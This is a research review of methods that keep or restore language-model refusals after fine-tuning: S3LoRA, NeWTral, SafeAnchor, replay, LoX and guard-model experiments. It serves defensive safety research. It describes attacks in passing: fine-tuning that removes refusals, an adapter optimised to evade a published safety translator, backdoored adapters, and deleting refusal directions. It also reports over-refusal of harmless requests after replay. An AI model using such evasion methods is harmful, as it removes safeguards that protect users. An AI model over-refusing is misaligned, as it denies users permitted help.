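| Planning, Llama-2-7B | 3.65 / 1.95 | 2.36 / 2.01 | 1.62 / 1.42 | 1.57 / 1.31 | 1.23 / 1.15 |
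| Agent tasks, Llama-2-7B | 22.14 / 2.38 | 21.15 / 2.04 | 17.39 / 1.95 | 15.74 / 1.76 | 16.34 / 1.52 |
| Dialogue summaries, Gemma-7B | – | 20.22 / 1.38 | 8.20 / 1.23 | 6.07 / 1.12 | 5.85 / 1.04 |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B | – | 25.31 / 1.83 | 7.54 / 1.15 | 5.64 / 1.21 | 4.75 / 1.03 |

S3LoRA beat Safe LoRA on both measures in all four tests, and its task scores were close to or better than ordinary LoRA's. The first two tests provide little evidence about repair, however, because ordinary LoRA had not raised attack success in them. On the planning data, deleting the updates to 20 layers instead of 10 raised attack success from 1.23% to 1.54%. This makes sense because deleting every update would return the model to its original rate of 3.65%.

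The last two tests are more informative, and they show large reductions. But SPLoRA, which also deletes ten layers but selects them by a different rule, does nearly as well. Perhaps deleting almost any ten layers would help, but Ao and Rumchurn did not test this by deleting ten at random.

### Are concentrated updates harmful?

Ao and Rumchurn acknowledge that they assume a general link between sharpness and risk. In support, they cite Wedin's theorem, which limits how far a perturbation can turn a matrix's singular directions. That limit depends on the size of the perturbation, which the index ignores, and the theorem has no bearing on whether the resulting behavior is harmful.

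Better evidence comes from work on backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed almost the same ratio for adapters on three small models. Used alone, the ratio ranked a random backdoored adapter and a random clean one correctly 75–83% of the time, averaged over four attention matrices. For each matrix, they decided after seeing the results whether a high or a low ratio indicated a backdoor. A detector combining 20 measurements made no mistakes on 100 new adapters per model, but it was first trained on 500 labeled adapters for each model family.

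This is only indirect support for S3LoRA. A backdoor that prints a fixed word after a trigger is a simple mapping, so it may well produce a concentrated update, while gradual loss of refusals may not. The clean adapters in this study included ones trained on Alpaca and Dolly, the datasets that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The detector therefore learned to classify as clean the kind of adapter that S3LoRA is supposed to repair.

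Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, looked at refusals more directly. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some of them to prefer harmful responses. A classifier separated the harmful adapters from the healthy ones perfectly. It gave about ten times as much weight to an adapter's direction, measured against the average healthy adapter, as to the shape of its spectrum. In a pilot run, the overall measures of size and concentration came within 4% of the healthy average after 600 steps of harmful training, which was also when behavior differed most.

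Among the adapters trained towards harm, the size of the update mattered as well as its direction, and larger updates almost always went with more harmful compliance. S3LoRA uses neither direction nor size, so these results count against its premise. However, they come from one small model, and the healthy adapters also differed in training method, which may have made them easier to recognize. The classifier failed completely on adapters that Paul built without gradient training, although those produced gibberish. Measuring direction also required a set of healthy adapters, so this approach still depends on a reference.

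### Neural weight translation

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) train a network to convert an unsafe adapter into a safer one. Their method, NeWTral, takes the adapter's weights as input and returns new weights. The user needs no prompts, training data or aligned checkpoint, and has to run the network only once for each adapter.

The network learns from pairs of adapters. Arazzi and colleagues used seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. For each subject, they trained one adapter on each of about ten datasets and a second on the same data mixed with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They used eight pairs per subject to train the network and two to test it. Each base model needs its own set of networks.

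They combined two kinds of translator. The cautious one learns a path from the unsafe weights to the safe ones and follows it in small steps. The aggressive one is a plain three-layer network that predicts the safe weights directly. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each LoRA matrix, such as its mean and norm, and blends the two outputs:

W_new = (1 − g)·W_cautious + g·W_aggressive

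The router's training penalizes distance from the cautious output and from the safe twin equally. If the aggressive output matched the safe twin exactly, the best g would be ½, halfway between the cautious and aggressive outputs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average g ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across matrix types.

The table shows averages over the seven models. Harmful answers are those that Llama Guard flagged, and accuracy is measured on 160 questions from the eight subjects.

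| Adapter | Harmful answers | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Subject data only | 67.1% | – |
| Cautious translator | 27.9% | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translator | 11.4% | −23.0 |
| Both, with the router | 12.2% | −3.7 |
| Safe twin | 3.1% | −2.8 |

The router provides nearly all of the aggressive translator's safety with a small fraction of its drawbacks. The result also holds for unfamiliar subjects. When Arazzi and colleagues left a subject out of training and tested on its adapters, harmful answers rose by only 0.7–6.7 points.

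The comparison with older methods is less fair. Averaged over three judges, NeWTral cut attack success from 71.4% to 10.5%, while Safe LoRA cut it only to 53.7%. But Safe LoRA works mainly by moving a model back towards its aligned starting point, and the base model used here had none, although Safe LoRA did receive the safe twin as a reference. On an instruct model, SPLoRA reduced attack success from 54.1% to 46.8%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 43.6%. NeWTral was not tested on an instruct model, and using it on one would require new pairs.

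### One correction for every subject?

Arazzi and colleagues argue that fixed safety subspaces fail because each subject needs its own correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted each unsafe adapter from its safe counterpart and compared the differences across subjects. The average cosine similarity between these differences was 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart.

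That is close to perpendicular, but unrelated matrices of this size would typically give less than 0.001, so the corrections do overlap slightly. A small overlap may be enough for repair, since the cautious translator removed more than half of the harmful answers while moving only about a quarter of the distance to the safe twin, at a cosine of 0.10 to the right direction.

The aggressive translator is even harder to reconcile with the argument. Its outputs for different subjects were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.909, yet they made the models much safer. One generic safe adapter would apparently work for every subject, though the models would lose some expertise. The router then mixes a moderate share of that generic adapter into a lightly corrected original, roughly as SafeMERGE blends in 30% of a safe update. Arazzi and colleagues did not compare NeWTral with SafeMERGE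 or with blending in one fixed safe adapter, so it is unclear how much the translation itself adds.

### The reference moves to an earlier stage

NeWTral's users don't need an aligned reference, but whoever publishes the translator does. The publisher needs safety data and dozens of safe twins, which are aligned references, for every base model. This arrangement is useful because one publisher can do the work for everyone who downloads adapters for that model. S3LoRA needs no aligned example at any stage, but its premise is much weaker than NeWTral's. NeWTral assumes that corrections learned from some adapters will suit others, and the tests on new subjects support this for adapters from the same training recipe.

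The evidence for NeWTral is weaker on adapters made by other people. Arazzi and colleagues applied it to 14 adapters from Hugging Face, and the overall rate of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Five of the 14 were made to remove refusals from instruct models but were tested on base models, so the experiment doesn't show how well NeWTral would repair those five in normal use.

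Weak safe twins could also limit the result. Llama Guard flagged 19.1% of answers from the twins for Qwen2.5-7B, far more than for any other model, and the translated adapters for that model were the least safe of the seven at 22.2%. This fits the idea that faults in the reference carry over to the translator, but the other two judges flagged only about 1% of the twins' answers. Two of the largest models also had fairly poor translations even though their twins were safe.

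Publishing the translator creates another weakness, because anyone can then design an adapter to evade it. Arazzi and colleagues optimized an unsafe adapter so that translation would turn it back into the harmful original. After translation, it answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without this optimization.

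## SafeAnchor and the evidence from repeated fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune the same model more than once, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Whether a constraint still protects refusals then raises three separate questions:

- Do refusals survive the run in which the constraint applies?
- Do they survive later runs if the developer applies the constraint again each time?
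- Do they survive later runs without any constraint?

Nearly all the experiments so far concern only the first question.

A post-hoc correction does not limit how the next person trains the model. Safe LoRA, for example, edits a finished update and leaves ordinary weights, all of which the next person can change. At best, it restores the refusals of the original aligned model, which Qi and colleagues removed by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Constraints that act during training have the same weakness. GuardSpace puts a projector inside the network, but anyone can multiply its matrices into one ordinary weight matrix and train that instead.

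Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *LoX* that an attacker has no reason to repair a model or accept limits on how to train it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service, however, runs the training itself and can impose the constraint every time.

Even an experiment with several tasks in a row may not show that a correction lasts. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA on sequences of tasks, they trained all the adapters without it and corrected them afterwards, so no training run started from a corrected model.

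### How SafeAnchor finds and protects its subspace

Guo and colleagues published SafeAnchor in April 2026 for developers who adapt one model to several domains in turn. It starts from 500 prompts with good responses, which are refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. For each example, it computes the gradient g of the response's log-probability with respect to the entries of a layer's LoRA matrices, written as one long list. Averaging over the N examples gives the empirical Fisher information matrix:

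F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

A large eigenvalue of F marks a direction in which a small change to the LoRA matrices would strongly affect the probability of these responses. SafeAnchor keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, enough to account for 90% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. On average this takes about eight directions per layer, although the list for one query matrix of Llama-2-7B has 131,072 entries.

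Suppose a layer has only two trainable numbers and the safety examples give the gradients (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3). F has eigenvalues 12.5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0.125 along (0.8, −0.6). The first eigenvalue accounts for 99% of their sum, so the safety subspace is the line through (0.6, 0.8). If a batch of medical questions then gives the gradient (2, 1), SafeAnchor subtracts the part along that line, (1.2, 1.6), and the training step uses only the remainder, (0.8, −0.6).

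Removing all of this part made the new domains harder to learn, so SafeAnchor adds back a fraction α of it:

α = max(0, 1 − 0.5·tr F)

Here tr F, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. A layer with a trace of 1 gets half of the removed part back, and a layer with a trace of 2 or more gets none.

After each domain, SafeAnchor computes new safety directions from the adapted model, concatenates them with the old ones and uses singular value decomposition to keep the strongest. If an old direction and its new counterpart have a cosine of 0.9, their average direction carries 95% of the pair's squared size, so the merged subspace keeps roughly the average and discards the difference. As this repeats, the subspace changes with the adapted model and retains less of what came from the original aligned model.

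Two further components train the model directly on safety. The anchor loss penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the 500 prompts. It compares the model with the version from the end of the previous domain, so it does not reverse safety lost in earlier domains. A monitoring step measures refusals on 200 other harmful prompts after each domain. If refusals fall more than 5% below their original level, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data.

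Because LoRA's B starts at zero and A affects the output only through B, the gradient for A starts at zero too. The first subspace can therefore contain only changes to B. The published algorithm initializes new LoRA matrices for each domain. If A gets new random values, the old directions in B no longer produce the same changes in the model. Guo and colleagues presumably reused the starting values or kept training the same adapter, since they report that successive subspaces are very similar, but the paper doesn't explain this.

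### Safety after three and five domains

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score is the average of three percentages, which measure refusals on the HarmBench set of harmful requests, truthfulness, and the absence of social bias. They reapplied each comparison method at every stage where its design allowed.

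| Method | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA after each domain | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept most of the original safety score and nearly all of LoRA's domain performance. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

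Reapplying the constraint slowed the loss but did not stop it. SafeAnchor's score on Llama-2 was 89.8 after the first domain, 87.1 after the second and 85.2 after the third, then fell to 83.4 after finance and 81.6 after science. It lost about two points with each added domain, while LoRA's score after all five was 24.9. Changing the order of the first three domains made little difference, with scores after the third between 83.9 and 85.2.

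These numbers warrant some caution. Two thirds of the safety score comes from measures other than refusals. To reach 91.4, the untuned model must have scored at least 74% on truthfulness, even with perfect results on the other two parts, and that would be high for this model. The monitoring results also don't match the reported average of 85.2 after the code stage. An appendix gives the trigger level as 86.83 and reports that the monitor intervened after that stage in two of five runs, raising their scores to about 89. If the other three runs were above the trigger level, the average should be at least 87.7. The monitor measures only refusals, which might explain the gap, but the appendix calculates its trigger level from the combined score.

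The comparison with Safe LoRA is also uncertain because the paper does not give Safe LoRA's threshold, which strongly affected the method's results elsewhere. Most importantly, Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune the finished model further without SafeAnchor, so their results answer only the first two questions.

### The subspace and the safety data

SafeAnchor uses safety examples both to find directions and to train the model. Guo and colleagues added its components one at a time, which helps to separate the two uses:

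| Version | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Complete method | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Complete method, subspace never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

SafeAnchor gains 41.6 points over LoRA, and relaxed projection accounts for 38.8 of them without training on any safety examples. Directing updates away from the safety subspace therefore seems to matter much more than the added safety training.

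Shrinkage is an unlikely explanation, because removing eight random directions out of 131,072 would reduce a random gradient's squared size by only about 0.006%. A more demanding control would compute the eight most sensitive directions from helpful answers alone. The 500 calibration examples include such answers, so the protected directions may support the model's chat behavior in general, including refusals. Protecting them would still be useful, but it would not show that safety has its own subspace.

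The safety score rose from 79.6 to 82.4 when the projection was relaxed. This is hard to explain, because relaxing the projection lets more of the update into the subspace, which should make the model less safe.

### Replaying refusals and copying the reference

A developer who controls every fine-tuning run could add safety examples to each one instead of using the subspace. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways to do this on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each model to complete Python code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another. Each task had 5,000 examples of its own and the same 500 safety examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless prompt that resembled an attack with a helpful answer.

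Supervised replay trains the model to produce these responses. Distillation trains it to match the original aligned model's scores for every possible next token in the same responses, so the aligned model serves as a reference. The table shows averages over three task orders. Each cell gives the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench requests, then the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused, both in percent.

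| Model | Untuned | No replay | Supervised replay | Distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 / 13.0 | 69.6 / 3.9 | 1.0 / 66.4 | 46.7 / 18.1 | 7.1 / 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 / 72.4 | 38.3 / 11.1 | 1.2 / 77.2 | 4.9 / 74.9 | 1.4 / 72.3 |

Distillation reproduced the reference models' behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Supervised replay made both models safer than their references, but Mistral refused five times as many harmless requests as before. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

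Scores on the three tasks were about the same with and without replay, so a developer who checked only those would miss the extra refusals. On Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered refusals of harmless requests by 11–15 points in the two task orders tested, but raised attack success by 1–6 points.

These results are much better than what Guo and colleagues got by mixing in 10% safety examples, although the share of safety data was about the same. The choice of examples may explain the difference, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the original model already refused and paired each with a refusal. The two studies also measured safety differently. Guo and colleagues did not test refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear whether SafeAnchor has the same side effect.

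Without replay, how much a task damaged safety depended heavily on the tasks before it. The science questions raised Llama's attack success rate from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, but when they came last, the rate ended at 47.7% on average. Testing a single fine-tuning run on a fresh aligned model can therefore badly underestimate the damage the same data would do later in a sequence.

### When the refusal direction turns

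Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked a refusal direction, the average activation at a fixed layer on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. On Mistral, the cosine between the final and original directions was 0.98 after distillation, 0.72 after supervised replay and 0.74 with no replay. Supervised replay produced the safest model and no replay the least safe, yet the direction turned by almost the same amount in both. The angle therefore shows that the model has changed, but not whether the change was good or bad.

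They then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the distilled Llama but only 6% in the model trained with supervised replay. Refusals in the second model must depend largely on something else, such as a direction that is clearer at another layer. The test used only 60 prompts and one layer per model, so it doesn't show what that is. Still, safe behavior doesn't require a constraint that holds one direction in place, and a developer who monitors only that direction could mistake a successful repair for damage.

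### LoX: strengthening V before release

SafeAnchor and replay both require the cooperation of whoever does the later training. Perin and colleagues instead modify the aligned model before release and then let others train it however they like. Their method, LoX (low-rank extrapolation), takes the k strongest output directions of V and adds α times the part of V that lies along them:

W_LoX = W_base + V + αP_kV

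In the earlier example, V has rows (3, 0.4) and (4, −0.3). Setting k = 1 and α = 1.25 changes them to (6.75, 0.4) and (9, −0.3). The largest singular value rises from 5 to 11.25, and the other stays at 0.5. Perin and colleagues believe that fine-tuning weakens refusals by counteracting V's top directions. If so, a larger component would take longer to cancel.

To choose k, Perin and colleagues add only V's k strongest components to the base weights and look for the smallest k at which the model is about as safe as the aligned one. For their main model, k was 6. This is some of the best evidence that the top directions of V can carry refusals. However, their V is purer than most because they made it themselves by training the Llama-2-7B base model on 65,600 preference examples from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

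The next table shows attack success rates after later unconstrained fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. The column headings give the number of alignment examples. The obedient-agent data comes from the second attack by Qi and colleagues.

| Later training data | Llama-2, 65,600 | Llama-2, 22,500 | Mistral, 65,600 | Mistral, 22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% → 0% | 47% → 13% | 22% → 10% | 12% → 10% |
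| Alpaca | 32% → 9% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 66% | 80% → 77% |
| Obedient agent | 84.3% → 42.3% | 69.3% → 81.3% | 36.6% → 3.3% | 48.3% → 16% |
| Dolly | 52% → 7% | – | – | – |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% → 9% | – | – | – |

The results for the main model are impressive, particularly after training on purely harmful data. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell by less than a point. The other models benefited less consistently. LoX barely helped Mistral after Alpaca, and it made the Llama model aligned with less data more vulnerable to the obedient-agent attack. Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX works better on models aligned with more data, which is clear for Llama but less so for Mistral.

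Longer training also weakened the protection. Perin and colleagues trained the main model on Dolly for up to six passes at higher learning rates and picked the most helpful checkpoint, as a user might. Attacks then succeeded 60% of the time without LoX and 33% with it, up from 7% with LoX in the shorter run. For school mathematics at the highest learning rate, LoX made no difference after the first and sixth passes and did worse than no LoX after the second. LoX therefore seems to delay the loss of refusals in many cases, but an ordinary user can still cause it by training for longer.

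The evidence for why LoX works is less convincing. Perin and colleagues measured how much of the total change from the base model lies in V's top directions, and found that fine-tuning lowers this share. But the share would fall even if fine-tuning left those directions unchanged, because the update adds to the total. A better argument for using the top directions is that amplifying all of V protected the model less and made its output incoherent at smaller values of α.

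They also did not test an attacker who knows about LoX. Such a test would be worthwhile, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments projection lost its advantage over simple shrinkage when attackers planned for weight-space repair. Someone who only wants a model without refusals can use the base model, which LoX requires and which is often public.

### Why a fixed subspace can go stale

A subspace computed before training can become a poor guide if training starts to push the weights into it, or if refusals come to depend on different directions.

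The first possibility is the drift described in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, in which curvature in the new task's loss turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions. As in SafeAnchor, these directions are the top eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix, but here the matrix covers the model's full weights. Suppose the task needs a weight x, refusals depend on a weight y, and the task loss is −x + 0.2xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only x. As x grows, the slope in the y direction, 0.2x, grows too and pushes y down. By time t, y is about −0.1t².

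A projector that removes the y part of every step would keep y at zero. The paper's theorems describe training without any projection, so its warning that projections will fail unless developers keep updating them does not follow from those theorems.

The case for updating depends on the other possibility, that the sensitive directions themselves turn. Guo and colleagues found that SafeAnchor's directions had an average cosine of 0.91 with the original ones after medical training and 0.82 after all three domains. If a single sensitive direction turned that far, an update perpendicular to its old position could have up to 41% of its length along the new position after one domain and up to 57% after three, though most updates would have far less.

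SafeAnchor's ablation most directly measures the effect of not updating the subspace. When Guo and colleagues never updated it, the safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. The fixed version still kept almost nine tenths of the improvement over LoRA, so in that setting at least, the subspace became outdated slowly.

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* test whether the original Fisher matrix can identify harmful updates. In full fine-tuning of two small models, updates from the more damaging datasets usually overlapped more with the matrix's sensitive directions. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track the damage. The paper suggests that LoRA may introduce strong new directions, which would be a problem for any constraint based on the old ones. The experiments don't measure how safety changes over time, so they don't test the paper's claim that alignment loss grows with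 the fourth power of training time.

### Evidence from guard models

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* directly tests a fixed safety subspace. It compares fine-tuning three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples with and without a penalty on how far activations move inside the original safety subspace.

| Guard model | Refusals: original → fine-tuned → with penalty | Movement: fine-tuned → with penalty |
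|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% → 75% | 48.6 → 30.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% → 25% | 46.0 → 38.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% → 20% | 17.2 → 17.2 |

WildGuard lost most of its refusals although its activations moved the least. The penalty then restored half of the lost refusals but barely changed how far the activations moved. Distance moved inside the subspace was therefore a poor guide to safety, although distances in different networks aren't really comparable.

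The refusal rates are weak evidence because they come from keyword matching on 20 prompts, and guard models mostly produce labels, not refusals. By this measure, the original LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of harmful prompts. A larger test of WildGuard used another model as judge. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty, and was 3.6% after fine-tuning with it.

Granite Guardian's collapse seems at least as likely to be the result of a numerical failure during the run as of a loss of safety. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless inputs was exactly zero, as were its similarity scores with the original model. A network whose activations had all become zero would produce the same numbers.

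### Changes in the final layers

Harmless training can also change how sensitive each layer is. *When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, measures this with the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals, which it calls sharpness. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. The same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold there. A constraint whose strength is based on measurements of the original model could therefore be too weak where sensitivity has grown.

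Part of the rise in sharpness may result from lost refusals, though. The calculation uses gradients on refusal responses, which get larger when the model assigns refusals lower probability. This wouldn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers. Sharpness also measures how sensitive the model is, not which directions matter, so the experiment doesn't show that the subspace rotated.

The paper argues that training on harmless data leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts a late step that turns recognition into refusal. In one test, copying the aligned model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. That result was almost guaranteed, because the choice of the next word depends only on this activation. The ease of repair is better evidence, since ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after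 the 100-example run, and 50 did the same after the 5,000-example run.

Training length mattered here too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.4% after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. A constraint that looks effective in a short test may fail in a run of realistic length.

For a developer who controls every fine-tuning run, training the model on a few refusals after each run might take much less compute than SafeAnchor. Models repaired this way mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests, as Mistral did after supervised replay. Guo and colleagues did not compare SafeAnchor with a short repair after every domain.
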